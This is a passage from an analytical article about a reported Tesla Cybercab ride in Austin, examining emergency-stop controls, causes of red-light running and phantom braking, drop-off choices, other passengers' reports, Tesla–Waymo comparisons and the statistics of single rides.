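But it is doubtful how much the button would have helped. With either Pull Over or Stop, the car searches for a safe place at the roadside. According to its own message, it was already doing that, and on Clarkson's account it was doing it badly. The red lights raise a similar problem, because after any ordinary request the same software still has to drive through every junction before it reaches a kerb it classes as safe. A passenger can ask a human cab driver to stop at a particular spot, but the closest equivalent in a Cybercab is to change the destination in the app, and the software still chooses exactly where to stop.

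The remaining option is the lever, which at town speeds should stop the car without it first looking for a place to park. But the lever also opens a door in traffic, and Tesla warns that misusing it could kill someone. The car had run some lights but hadn't hit anything, so sitting still with the belt fastened was a reasonable decision. "Nothing I could do" is wrong, since the car had equipment for stopping it, but it is nearly true that there was no safe way to stop the car at once.

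### The argument over an immediate-stop button

Waymo's passengers are in a similar position. They can press a pull-over button on the screen or in the app, or call a support agent, but the driving system determines where the car stops. Waymo's Jaguar taxis still have a steering wheel and pedals, but the company forbids passengers to use them. Its remote staff seem to have less direct control than Tesla's, since TechSpot noted that Tesla's rivals insist their staff only advise the driving system.

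Tesla has already built a button that stops its Model Y taxis immediately. Teslarati reported that a safety monitor in Austin pressed "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen in June 2025, when one of the taxis had trouble behind a delivery truck that was parking. The *Rider Guide* lists no such button for the Cybercab. Passengers can stop the car immediately only by pulling the door lever.

There are good reasons not to give every passenger that button. A car that stops in a live lane may cause a crash behind it or block a junction, a railway crossing or a fire engine. The Autopian calls it "terrible" that driver-assistance systems stop in the lane when they develop a fault, and welcomes the Cybercab's ability to get off the road before stopping. Passengers would also press the button by accident, for fun or when drunk, and they usually see less of the traffic than the car's cameras capture.

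Railways have dealt with the same problem. The emergency cord on older British trains applied the brakes directly. On many newer trains, the driver can override a passenger's alarm and continue to a safer place to stop, for example if the train is on fire in a tunnel. This works because the passenger is usually worried about something other than the driver. A Cybercab has no driver, so the passenger's request to stop goes to the driving system, which may itself be at fault.

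This is the main argument for a separate control: an emergency stop should depend as little as possible on whatever has failed. To pull over, the car has to find a gap, perhaps change lanes, and judge whether a stretch of kerb is legal and clear. To stop in its lane, it only has to keep between the lines and slow down. The braking need not be violent either. Slowing at three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity, a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) needs

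$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 2.94} \approx 31 \text{ metres},$$

or about 100 feet, and takes under five seconds. An attentive driver behind can cope with that.

The greater danger comes once the car has stopped in the road. This is more dangerous on a fast highway, where few drivers expect a stationary car ahead, than on a city street, where they steer round stopped delivery vans all day. Tesla makes the same distinction when it warns that at high speed the lever may only start a pull-over.

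A small separate controller could apply the brakes even if the main driving software had failed, but something would still have to steer, because a car that brakes on a bend without steering will leave its lane. Tesla has not explained which system stops the car after a passenger pulls the lever. The lever releases the door mechanically, but the car's computers presumably have to register the open door and apply the brakes, so even this last resort may rely on some of the equipment that the passenger no longer trusts.

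The case for the button seems stronger on city streets, at least in a modified form. Pressing it could first request an ordinary pull-over. If the car had not parked within, say, 30 seconds, it would clear any junction, stop gently in its lane with the hazard lights on, and call Support. This could have cut Clarkson's ten minutes to less than one. Some people would misuse the button, but Tesla knows who booked each ride and has a camera in the cabin.

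Tesla's present arrangement is harder to defend than either having the button or leaving it out. The objections to letting passengers stop in traffic apply equally to the lever, which also opens the door. Tesla probably started from the need for a mechanical way out when the power fails, and then had to decide what the car should do if somebody used it at 30 mph. Stopping in the lane is a sensible response to that, but the lever is a poor choice as the only way to make a taxi that is driving badly stop where it is.

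## Why a driverless car might run a light, brake for nothing or fail to stop

Nobody has established why Clarkson's Cybercab drove as he described, and Potter lists the faults without giving a cause. Researchers know a fair amount about how such faults arise, and some causes would be far more worrying than others. Clarkson may also have misread what he saw at the red lights, in which case the car may have broken no law.

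### Four ways to run a red light

To obey a traffic light, a car must detect the signal, identify its colour, determine whether it applies to the car's lane and direction, and then stop or go. Tesla's single network must do all four jobs without a separate part for each.

Seeing a signal is hard because the car has to do it early. At 40 mph, the car needs about 231 feet to stop comfortably. From that distance, a 12-inch signal lens fills a quarter of a degree, and a camera that spreads 2,900 pixels over a 100-degree view would record it as a dot about seven pixels wide. A low sun, a lorry or dirt on the camera can hide it. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a handbook for American traffic engineers, recommends 12-inch lenses, back plates and clear sight lines to help human drivers notice signals, and these should help cameras too.

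Reading the colour is probably the easiest of the four jobs. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which presents a dataset of unusual driving scenes, tested a simple colour reader that uses no neural network. It picks out the bright pixels within a light and checks which range of hues they fall into. On 11,318 hand-labelled lights, it matched the label 97.81% of the time. Most of the errors involved yellow, whose hue range overlaps with the one for red. However, the colour reader was given the exact outline of each light, which is a large advantage over a car on the road.

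A moving car also has to track the light's colour as it changes. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, treats stable readings over time as part of the task. If the software reacts to every image, one bad reading can make the car brake or go, but waiting until several images show the same colour means it detects a real change slightly later.

Working out which signal applies to the car is harder. A large American junction may have separate lights for turning left and going straight on, with the lights of the next junction visible behind them. One common method is to store the position of every signal on a detailed map and calculate where each should appear in the camera image, according to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025). Developers without such maps have used rules of thumb, such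 as obeying the largest and highest light in view, but these often fail at complex junctions. Waymo maps its service areas in detail. Tesla has long argued that its cars don't need such maps, so its network probably has to learn from examples which light applies to which lane.

*One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programs do this from a single photograph. The team, from Zhejiang University, the Chinese carmaker BYD and Shanghai DianJi University, used 23,904 photographs of junctions for training and 5,147 for testing, all taken from the front of a car. For each photograph, a program had to determine whether the lights allowed the car to go straight on, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn.

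The team's own program got 93.6% of these answers right, but when the lights forbade a manoeuvre, it wrongly allowed it 13.7% of the time. Judging from the error rates, the lights forbade only about 24% of the manoeuvres, so even a program that always answered "go" would have scored about 76%.

| Program | Forbidden manoeuvres it allowed | Permitted manoeuvres it forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a general AI model with no training on the task | 1.3% | 48.8% |
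| Zou and colleagues' program | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Swin-Tiny, an image network trained on the task | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| ResNet-50, an older image network trained on the task | 26.5% | 3.0% |
| TopoPoint, which first works out how lanes and signals connect | 52.3% | 1.0% |

A car using one of these programs would not run red lights at these rates, because it would get dozens of images a second as it approached a junction and have many chances to correct a mistake. The more useful result is that every program that allowed more forbidden manoeuvres than another also forbade fewer permitted ones. Nemotron almost never allowed a forbidden manoeuvre, but a car that followed its answers would refuse nearly half of the permitted ones.

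A car may fail to stop at a red light even when its software has the correct colour. *DriveZero* (2026) tested a driving network in simulation and supplied the colour of each light as data, already matched to the right stretch of road, so the network didn't have to see or interpret the signals. Its red-light violation rate was still 3.88%, counting only scenes in which the recorded human driver had obeyed the signal. Adding a training objective for stopping at red lights cut the rate to 2.03%.

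That change also lowered all six of the network's overall driving scores, because the benchmark, nuPlan, does not count red-light violations. A developer who chose between versions by these scores alone would have rejected the safer one.

One reason for such failures is that braking is rare in the training data. A network that learns by copying human drivers is trained to reduce its average error over a huge number of recorded moments, and in most of them the driver is cruising. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that hard braking made up about 1.5% of the images in their data and moving off from a standstill about 2.8%. A network can therefore be poor at both and still have a low average error.

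The team, at the chipmaker Qualcomm, tried two remedies. They gave rare moments up to 15 times the normal weight in training, and they made the network report the colour of the relevant light and the position of the stop line. Suppose that every hard-braking image got the full weight of 15 and every other image kept a weight of 1. The share of the total weight that goes to hard braking would then rise from 1.5% to

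$$\frac{0.015 \times 15}{0.015 \times 15 + 0.985} \approx 19\%.$$

For the test, the network took half a second of video from a recorded drive and predicted the car's path for the next five seconds. Without either remedy, the predicted path crossed the stop line in 7.3% of the cases where the human driver had stayed behind it. With both, it crossed in 6.8%. But the share of green lights at which the network wrongly predicted a stop rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

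This is a small gain, and Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error. The network also wasn't driving, so it couldn't correct a bad prediction half a second later. Tesla has far more driving data and may already use similar methods. But its cars have the same basic problem, and NHTSA is investigating privately owned Teslas that ran red lights on supervised FSD.

If Clarkson's car really ran several red lights within ten minutes, misreading the colour is the least likely explanation, because even a crude program rarely confuses red with green. Repeated failures suggest a lasting cause, such as low sun along one street or a weakness in matching signals to lanes at large junctions. The most worrying possibility is that the network detected the red lights and the car went anyway, a fault that a clean camera or a better map would not fix.

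### When a passenger could be mistaken

The Texas Transportation Code's *Traffic Signs, Signals, and Markings* chapter lets a driver turn right on red, or turn left on red from one one-way street into another, after stopping and giving way, unless a sign forbids it. A flashing red light works like a stop sign, so a car may drive straight through after stopping.

The British rules, which the government sets out in *Traffic signals*, are stricter on almost every point.

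| Signal | Texas | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Steady yellow (amber in Britain) | A warning that red is coming; cars may still enter | Stop, unless the car has crossed the line or is so close that stopping might cause an accident |
| Steady red, going straight on | Stop and wait | Stop and wait |
| Steady red, turning | Right after stopping; left after stopping if both streets are one-way | Only if a green arrow shows |
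| Flashing red | Stop, then go when safe | Stop; used at places such as level crossings and fire stations |

Texas law requires a Cybercab to stop before turning on red, but a neural network that copies human drivers may learn to roll through instead. According to the National Academies, around 40% of American drivers don't stop completely before turning right on red. If Clarkson's car did the same, it broke the law and he was right.

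A more interesting source of error is a light that changes while the car is crossing. Take a car travelling at 40 mph, or 58.7 feet per second, on a level road. Suppose it takes 1 second to react, which the National Academies use as the nominal figure for human drivers, and then brakes at 10 feet per second squared, which is firm but comfortable. It needs

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 58.7 \times 1 + \frac{58.7^2}{2 \times 10} \approx 231 \text{ feet}$$

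to stop. The University of Idaho's *Right of Way Change*, a teaching text for traffic engineers, does the same sum for 35 mph and gets 184 feet.

Engineers choose the length of the yellow light to match. The standard formula for a level road is

$$Y = t + \frac{v}{2a} = 1 + \frac{58.7}{20} \approx 3.9 \text{ seconds},$$

which is the time the car takes to cover those 231 feet without slowing down. A car that is closer when the yellow light appears can reach the stop line before the red. A car that is further away can stop. A car exactly 231 feet away can do either, and if it keeps going, it reaches the line as the light turns red.

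Its passenger then sees a red light for the whole crossing. If the junction is 60 feet wide and the car is 20 feet long, the car takes about 1.4 seconds to clear it. Traffic engineers allow for this by keeping the lights in the other directions red for a moment longer.

The position of the lights makes the mistake easier to make. American signals usually hang on the far side of the junction, so a passenger sees them straight ahead while crossing. In Britain the main signal stands at the stop line and the car passes it on entering, although there is usually a duplicate across the junction. A British passenger might also look at the wrong light, such as a red arrow for the left-turn lane when the light for cars going straight on is green.

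Texas law is fairly lenient about late crossings. A yellow light there is only a warning, and drivers must stop if the light is red before they enter the junction. According to the Star-Telegram's *Can you get a ticket if a yellow light turns red*, a driver's legal position depends on timing and on whether they could have stopped. In Britain, drivers should stop for an amber light if they can do so safely.

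This defence covers only a narrow set of cases. A car travelling at 40 mph, 300 feet from the line when the yellow appears, has plenty of room to stop. If it keeps going at that speed, it reaches the line about 1.2 seconds after the light turns red. The defence also doesn't apply to a car that turns right without stopping, arrives once the cross traffic has a green light, or waits at a red light and then drives straight on.

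A car speeding at 50 mph on the same street needs about 342 feet to stop but covers only 286 feet during a 3.9-second yellow. If its distance from the intersection is between those two figures when the light turns yellow, it must either brake harder than is comfortable or enter on red. Engineers call this 56-foot stretch the dilemma zone. A yellow that is too short creates the same problem for drivers who keep to the limit, and the Federal Highway Administration warns that it causes unintentional red-light running. A car whose software starts to slow for a yellow and then continues could also enter on red, because slowing delays its arrival.

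Clarkson could easily have misjudged one late yellow, but misjudgement is less likely to explain "a few" red lights in one short ride. Knowing the colour of the light when the front of the car crossed the stop line would settle each case.

### Why cars brake for nothing

Phantom braking comes from having to act on uncertain evidence. A dark patch ahead might be a shadow or a tyre, and a car that waits until it is sure may hit the tyre. Suppose the software puts the probability of a real obstacle at $p$. If $C_m$ is the cost of hitting something real and $C_f$ the cost of braking for nothing, braking is the better choice when

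$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above 1%. When the chance is close to 1%, there is usually nothing there. A cautious design will therefore cause some phantom braking, and a car whose maker had removed all of it would almost certainly miss real obstacles.

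But braking for nothing is also dangerous, because the driver behind has no reason to expect it. The formula also allows only full braking or none. A good driver who isn't sure about a dark patch will lift off the accelerator, look again and brake hard only if the patch turns out to be solid. Clarkson complained about hard braking, which suggests that the car either overestimated the probability of an obstacle or detected the supposed obstacle late.

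Even very rare errors add up, because each camera records 36 images a second, or 21,600 in ten minutes. An error in one image out of 10,000 would cause about two false alarms in that time. To prevent these, software can ignore an object until it has appeared in, say, five images in a row. This delays the car's reaction by 0.14 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels eight feet. The check works well against random flickers but poorly against shadows, because a shadow looks much the same in every image.

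Training a driving network to brake for hazards doesn't necessarily stop it from braking unnecessarily. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests of several networks on recordings from a Ford E-Transit van with three forward-facing cameras. One network scored 0 for braking in response to a hazard. Extra training raised this to 0.640 with one method and 0.439 with another, but the rate of unnecessary braking stayed at 1.000, the highest possible. This was a research network tested on unfamiliar recordings, and no company would put a car that drove this way on the road, but the results show that developers have to measure missed braking and unnecessary braking separately.

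Clarkson may also have missed a real reason to brake. The car's cameras point in every direction, so it might have braked for a cyclist coming up on one side or a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van and then stepped back. It may also have predicted that another car would pull out, which would be a reason to brake even if the other car then stayed put. Clarkson was probably right that some of the stops were for nothing, but his account doesn't show how many.

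### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar as well

Tesla's critics often blame its lack of radar and lidar for phantom braking. A shadow may look like a tyre in a picture, but lidar can detect that the road under the shadow is flat. Radar measures distance and relative speed, and it copes better than cameras with darkness and fog.

The critics' most direct evidence comes from Tesla's own cars. In 2021 the company began selling Model 3s and Model Ys without radar in the United States. By February 2022, NHTSA had received 354 complaints of unexpected braking over nine months and opened an investigation covering about 416,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The timing fits the theory that removing radar caused the braking, but Tesla was also changing its software, and press coverage encouraged more owners to complain. Critics also point to Waymo's much longer driverless record, but Waymo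 uses detailed maps and differs from Tesla in many other ways, so nobody can credit that record to lidar alone.

Tesla's best argument is that extra sensors produce false alarms too. The radar in its older cars judged height poorly, so a bridge over the road could register as a stationary object in the lane. Musk has also asked which sensor a car should trust when their readings conflict, and argues that such conflicts make it less safe. A recall by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, gives him some support. Its cars had lidar and radar, and in 2024 it recalled nearly 1,200 of them because they could brake hard unexpectedly.

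One answer to Musk's question is a fixed rule for when to brake. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of real obstacles and each raise a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches of road, and that their errors are unrelated. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but has false alarms on about 2% of empty stretches. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses this, with about 2% of obstacles missed and false alarms on only 0.01% of empty stretches. Better software can choose which sensor to rely on in each case, such as the lidar for a shadow and the camera for a cloud of steam, which lidar may detect as a solid object.

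Cameras and lidar do not fail independently, since heavy rain affects both. Even so, adding lidar should make it possible to reduce both needless braking and failures to stop, provided that engineers combine the two sensors well. On phantom braking, the case for adding lidar is therefore stronger than the case against it. But lidar does not guarantee a good result, as Cruise's recall shows, and Tesla's cars have driven 10 million autonomous miles without it.

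The dispute has little bearing on the red lights. Neither radar nor ordinary lidar can detect the colour of a signal, so Waymo's cars depend on cameras for that, as Tesla's do. For traffic lights, the more important difference between the companies is probably the map.

### Why a car drives past a good place to stop

Tesla has not published how a Cybercab chooses where to let a passenger out, but any driverless taxi has to solve roughly the same problem. It needs a legal stopping place by the kerb near the destination, with a gap long enough for the car and room to open a door, and it has to get there without cutting across a cyclist or blocking traffic. The software then has to choose between a good place further away and a worse one nearby. This kind of compromise may explain why the first of Clarkson's cars stopped round the corner from the pickup point.

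A passenger has looser standards for where a car can stop. Cab drivers readily stop across a driveway or beside a fire hydrant for ten seconds. A car whose software rules out driveways, hydrants, bus stops and cycle lanes may find nowhere acceptable to stop on a whole block, while its passenger sees several places where a human driver would have pulled in.

A car at 25 mph also needs about 134 feet to stop if it slows gently, at 5 feet per second squared. A gap between parked cars is hard to see from that far back because the nearer cars hide it. By the time the passenger can look straight into the gap, the car would have to brake hard to use it. A human driver might stop just beyond the gap and reverse, but a cautious driverless car is more likely to continue and look for another place.

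Missing a stop can add a lot of time to a trip, because the car may have to go round the block and may not be allowed to take the shortest route. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September a passenger's trip of about 10 minutes to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, took 70 minutes because the car could not use highways. The delay was unrelated to finding a kerb, but any such restriction would also lengthen the loop back to a missed stop.

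During the false stop near the end of Clarkson's ride, the car may only have been waiting for traffic. Or it may have started to pull in and then abandoned the spot, perhaps because a cyclist was approaching or the kerb looked different up close. Software that rescores possible stopping places with every image can also switch back and forth between two that are almost equally good. Engineers usually prevent this by making the software keep its current choice unless another is clearly better.

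Searching for a place to stop involves the same trade-off between errors as braking. Stopping in a bad place could lead to a door being opened into a cyclist's path, while driving past a good one wastes a minute, so strict standards make sense at first. They make less sense after several minutes, when the passenger badly wants to get out. A well-designed car would relax its standards as the search went on, first accepting places farther from the destination and then places that aren't proper parking spaces, until it accepted any spot where it could stop without endangering anyone. If Clarkson's estimate of ten minutes is even roughly right, and the car spent most of that time searching, then either Tesla had not given it such a rule or the rule did not work.

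## Other passengers' reports and comparison rides

Clarkson's column seems to be the only published account of a Cybercab running red lights. Passengers have reported problems similar to most of his other complaints, including hard braking for no clear reason, a car that kept missing a turn and a screen that gave false information about the ride. Most of these reports are about Model Ys, because Cybercabs have carried the public only since September 2026.

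| Date | What happened | Vehicle and city | Safety monitor | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Drove in a lane for oncoming traffic | Model Y, Austin | Yes | Passenger's video |
| 22 June 2025 | Braked hard near stopped police cars | Model Y, Austin | Yes | Video on YouTube |
| By 24 June 2025 | Touched a parked car | Model Y, Austin | Yes | Video on X |
| July 2025 | "Almost perfect" 42-minute ride | Model Y, Austin | Yes, and stepped in once | Not known |
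| April 2026 | Screen told the passenger to get out at 40 mph | Model Y, Dallas | Not stated | Passenger's post on X |
| Spring 2026 | Missed the same left turn four times | Model Y, Dallas | Not stated | None published |
| August 2026 | Drove through plastic posts | Model Y, Austin | No | Passenger's video |
| September 2026 | Smooth ride on the first public day | Cybercab, Austin | No | Passenger's post on X |
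| September 2026 | Stopped for a man who jumped in front of it | Cybercab, Austin | No | Bystander's video |
| September 2026 | Took 70 minutes over a 10-minute trip | Cybercab, Austin | No | Passenger's picture |
| November 2026 | Met a Waymo in the wrong lane | Cybercab, Austin | No | Passenger's photographs |

There is no known public reply from Tesla to any of these reports.

### The Austin launch

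Tesla chose most of the passengers for Robotaxi's first day. They were largely Tesla-friendly influencers who had travelled to Austin, according to Fortune (2025), and their first impressions were heavily positive. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush who was recommending Tesla's shares, called his experience "very impressive". The complaints were mostly about long waits and distant pickup points. One pair of passengers had to look for their car on foot.

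Rob Maurer, a Tesla investor and former host of a podcast about the company, filmed the most serious fault. According to *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), his Model Y began a left turn, swerved back, briefly drove in a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and then crossed a double yellow line to reach the left-turn lane. Maurer said that no oncoming vehicle was in sight and that it wasn't a safety issue, although the driver behind honked. His video is strong evidence because, as an investor, he would have wanted the ride to go well.

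Ed Niedermeyer, who wrote a critical book about Tesla, posted a video of a Robotaxi braking hard after it passed police cars that were not in its way. He said it nearly stopped twice. This report is the closest to Clarkson's complaint about phantom braking, although the software may have been reacting to the police cars.

Within three days, The Verge had published *Here's a running list of all of Tesla's robotaxi mishaps so far* (Hawkins, 2025), which included phantom braking and passengers dropped off in busy intersections. *A Tesla Robotaxi Already Had Its First Accident* (Stumpf, 2025) described another video, in which a Robotaxi made an awkward turn into a parked car, with little or no damage.

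For once, outsiders had a rough count of the rides, because Elluswamy posted a photograph of Tesla's command centre in which a screen showed 112 rides and 499 miles. If that was the whole day's total, Maurer's ride alone puts the share of rides with a serious driving error at 1 in 112, or 0.9%, at minimum. The true share could have been higher, since nobody outside Tesla checked the other 111. The figure comes from one day with an early version of the software, so it is weak evidence of how a Cybercab drives in autumn 2026.

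In July 2025 Joe Tegtmeyer, who is known for filming Tesla's Austin factory from a drone, called his 42-minute ride "almost perfect", even though the monitor had stepped in at a railway crossing, according to a later Fortune (2025) article. The car might have corrected itself a moment later, but a Cybercab has no monitor to step in if it doesn't.

### Model Y rides in 2026

Reuters reporters tried the service in Dallas and Houston soon after it opened there. *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (Reuters, 2026) describes a failure similar to Clarkson's missed stop. On one Dallas ride, the car had to turn left at a junction facing a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs. It went straight on instead, made right turns round the block to try again, and missed the turn four times in all. The car made the turn soon after the reporter explained the problem to a remote attendant.

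The software may have misclassified a legal turn as a wrong-way entry. If so, it repeatedly erred on the side of caution, as Clarkson's car may have done when it kept rejecting places to stop. The attendant may have fixed the problem, although Reuters could not see what he or she did.

Reuters' reporter also had trouble getting dropped off. A car left him 15 minutes' walk from Dallas City Hall, and a support agent told him the area was "restricted", although it was inside the service area on the map Tesla had posted. Another ride left him across a freeway from the farmers' market he wanted.

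A rider in Dallas posted that his screen had frozen on a message telling him to exit safely while the car was travelling at 40 mph, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026). The assistant in Clarkson's first car made the opposite mistake, telling him that a stationary car was moving.

The second report came from one of several Tesla enthusiasts who complained in August 2026, mostly about missed pickups. According to Electrek, this rider said support staff had "manually" driven the car to the destination. Tesla had told Senator Markey that its operators could drive a car at no more than 10 mph, so either the destination was close or the staff member had only assisted the car, for example by approving a route.

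Some of the evidence from Model Ys is favorable. William White, the Austin police lieutenant who oversees driverless vehicles for the city, told Reuters in May that Tesla had had no major crashes there and no traffic citations. But he complained that on several test rides in 2025, the cars consistently drove 5 mph over the limit. Tesla told him it was safer to keep up with traffic. These few rides are unusually good evidence about the whole fleet, because the cars behaved the same way each time and the company confirmed that the speeding was deliberate.

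### The ride through the bollards

On 17 August 2026, a Reddit user who regularly films Tesla's driverless rides posted a video from the front passenger seat of a Model Y. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) reports that the car turned into a corner of a junction closed to traffic by flexible plastic posts. It stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and sat there for a while. Then it pushed through the posts with a thud and drove on. Nobody was hurt. Other Reddit users identified the corner and found the posts in Street View images from February 2024, so the posts were not new.

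Journalists disagreed about the cause. Electrek argued that the car had clearly detected the posts, since it stopped for them, and that it went wrong in what it did next. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* suggested that the car was trying to fit between two of them. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* pointed to Tesla's decision not to use detailed maps, which would explain why the car entered the corner but not why it drove out through the posts. TechRadar also noted that a remote operator might have authorised the move.

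Electrek is probably right that the car had detected something, and Carscoops' explanation fits the creeping back and forth. But the video shows only the car's movements, not what the network had identified, how wide it estimated the gap to be, or whether somebody in an office had clicked "proceed". A video from Clarkson's ride would have the same limits. It could confirm that a light was red when the car crossed the line, but finding out why the car kept going would require Tesla's records.

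Four weeks before the video appeared, Elluswamy told investors that Robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents". The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* points out that Tesla has not defined "notable". The term might exclude flattening some plastic posts or running a red light when no other car was near.

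### Cybercab rides since September 2026

The first public reviews of the Cybercab were favourable, and again came mainly from Tesla's admirers. Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla promoter who took one of the first public rides, praised the cabin and the soft suspension and called the software "VERY smooth" (quoted in TechRadar, 2026). An anonymous Chinese account, 元气补给占 (2026), wrote in *特斯拉无人驾驶出租车在奥斯汀上路，全程丝滑平顺* that the ride was smooth throughout and felt steadier than supervised FSD in the poster's own car.

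A bystander's video from early September shows a man hiding behind a pole and jumping into the road in front of the Cybercab, then running alongside it and trying again. The car stopped every time, according to Carscoops' *PSA*. Stopping for a person who appears suddenly is one of the most important things a taxi does. The stops also held up a Jeep behind the Cybercab, and its driver had to change lanes.

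The passenger whose 10-minute trip took 70 minutes jokingly titled his Reddit post "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour". Lambert reported that the passenger could have ended the ride at any time. He had booked a car from a supermarket to the Domain. According to other riders, Robotaxis in Austin avoid level crossings as well as highways, so the car had to follow a railway line south to a bridge in East Austin where it could cross. Tesla has not explained why it avoids the crossings, but it may have ruled them out because of incidents like the one on Tegtmeyer's ride. The fare was $20, and the app had shown him an estimated price but no estimated time.

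By this account, the car drove safely but the passenger had a miserable trip. Counting this ride and Clarkson's together as "bad rides" would mix up two very different problems.

In November, Cybercab passenger Chase Dowling photographed a Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car. He said the Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane while a second Waymo pulled up behind him (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). By his account the Cybercab had done nothing wrong, though a passing driver who saw only the standoff might easily have blamed it.

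Photographs are even less conclusive. In October, one showed a Cybercab in Philadelphia that had lost an entire door panel in a crash. *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026) reported that nobody knew who was at fault. Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis there, so the car was presumably not carrying a paying passenger.

Uneventful rides produce few detailed reports. In November the anonymous Chinese account 人间百味集 (2026) posted a clip of a Cybercab in Austin, *特斯拉Cybercab自动驾驶现身Austin，无方向盘前排纯平*, remarking that there was little worth posting, so it showed a small detour. The technology blogger Matt Birchler also took a ride, but his verdict in *Tesla Cybertaxi first impressions* (Birchler, 2026) is available only to paying subscribers.

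### Waymo's red light in Dallas

A Waymo robotaxi also ran a red light in Dallas, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. A driver's dashcam filmed it entering a busy junction on Irving Boulevard and crossing through moving traffic. Other drivers avoided it and nobody was hurt. The man who filmed it said the car had kept edging forward as if to turn, then drove straight out. The story was out by 12 May 2026, the date of *Fox 4 KDFW News Feature* (2026), a notice from the University of Texas's Center for Autonomy, whose member Neel Bhatt commented on the video.

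Waymo replied that the light was "heavily dimmed" when seen from the right-turn lane, and that it was working on the problem. This is plausible, because some American signals have lenses or louvres that hide them from neighbouring lanes. But Waymo didn't explain why the car went. Waymo's detailed maps should have shown that the junction had a signal, and a car that can't read a signal on its map ought to wait.

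Even so, the reply makes the Dallas video more useful than most, because it confirms that the car entered on red and suggests a cause that engineers could check at the junction. Clarkson's readers have no such confirmation or suggested cause for the Austin ride.

The Dallas case also weakens two simple explanations of Clarkson's ride. Waymo's car had lidar, radar and a detailed map, so having all three does not prevent red-light running. Waymo also has a much longer driverless record than Tesla, and its car still had this fault. The video can't show whether Waymo's cars run red lights more or less often than Tesla's.

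### Comparison rides in San Francisco

Several people have tried to compare Tesla and Waymo by riding in both. In March 2024 Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, drove a Tesla Model X on supervised FSD for 45 minutes in San Francisco and had to intervene twice. He also spent more than two hours in driverless Waymos and noticed no mistakes.

This is better evidence than it may seem. Suppose the two systems made mistakes at the same rate per hour. Lee spent 45 of about 165 minutes in the Tesla, so the chance that both mistakes would fall in that part of his time is

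$$\left(\frac{45}{165}\right)^2 \approx 7\%.$$

That is suggestive, but two mistakes are a very small sample. The comparison is also uneven because Lee was responsible for the driving in the Tesla but was only a passenger in the Waymo. A careful driver takes over before he is sure that the car has made a mistake, and as a passenger Lee could easily have missed an error that caused no trouble.

According to second-hand accounts of another San Francisco comparison, a supervised Tesla drove through a red light and a Waymo did not. Clarkson reported the same fault, which supports the idea that Tesla's software has had trouble with signals. But the Tesla was an owner's car with a human behind the wheel, so the comparison is between a driver-assistance system and a taxi service. One clean Waymo ride also doesn't show that Waymos stop at every red light, and the driver in Dallas encountered one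 that didn't.

The result depends on what the tester measures. Notebookcheck's *Tesla vs Waymo self-driving test has FSD 13 arriving at the destination* (2024) covers a December 2024 test that favoured Tesla on journey time. Both that result and Lee's could be right, since a car can be quicker and make more mistakes. All of these tests are also old, given how quickly the software changes. Lee's Tesla ran version 12.3, which is much older than the version 15 builds in the Robotaxi fleet.

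### How much one ride can show

Clarkson took one ride in a moving Cybercab and reported a serious driving fault. If his ride was a random draw from all Cybercab rides, the chance of this result was $p$, the share of rides on which the car commits such a fault.

A 95% confidence interval contains the values of $p$ that fit the result reasonably well. The usual method leaves out any value so low that at least this many failures would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and any value so high that at most this many would happen less than 2.5% of the time. With one ride, the first rule excludes everything below 2.5%. The second excludes nothing, because a car that fails on every ride would give this result. The interval therefore runs from 2.5% to 100%.

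In general, if all $n$ rides out of $n$ are faulty, the lower limit is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

Counting Clarkson's first booking, when the car didn't move, as a second failure would raise the limit to about 16%. But failing to move is a different problem from running red lights, and two bookings minutes apart in the same place are hardly independent.

The same calculation applies to good rides. One faultless ride gives an interval from 0 to 97.5% for the share of rides with a fault, so Merritt's smooth trip is almost no evidence that the fleet is safe. Someone would need about 3,700 faultless rides in a row, or one a day for about ten years, to bring the upper limit down to 1 ride in 1,000.

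Even the lower limit of 2.5% assumes that the ride was a random draw, but the rides people read about are not a random sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet gives 10,000 rides a day and 1 in 1,000 has a serious fault. That makes ten faulty rides a day, or about 300 a month. Suppose half the passengers on faulty rides post a video, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the other passengers.

| Invented example | Faulty rides | Uneventful rides |
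|---|---|---|
| Rides per day | 10 | 9,990 |
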